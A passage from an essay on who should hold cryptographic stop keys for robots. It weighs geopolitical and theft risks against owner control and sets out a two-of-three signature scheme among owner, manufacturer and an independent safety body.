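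The same power could halt a political opponent's business or a neighbouring country's hospitals. Robots are sold abroad, so a government may have influence over machines far outside its territory. China's industry ministry counts more than 400 Chinese humanoid models, over half of the world's total, according to Xinhua. If their manufacturers held the stop keys, foreign factories that used these robots would depend on companies subject to Chinese law. Buyers of American robots would have the same concern about the US government. If one stop key worked across manufacturers, a thief who stole it could halt robots throughout the economy.

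For most workplaces, the owner is the best default issuer. The owner is responsible for the workers, pays for unwanted stops, and can keep the robots running if the manufacturer goes out of business. The manufacturer can send signed warnings about faults, and the owner's server could be set to act on the most serious ones automatically.

Robots that work among the public need an outside check on the owner. One option is to require signatures from any two of the owner, the manufacturer and an independent safety body. The owner and the safety body could then keep a robot running during a commercial dispute, while the manufacturer and the safety body could stop a faulty one against the owner's wishes. Nobody with only one key, including a thief, could do either. This works only if the safety body has its own staff and servers, and can respond at any hour when the other two disagree.
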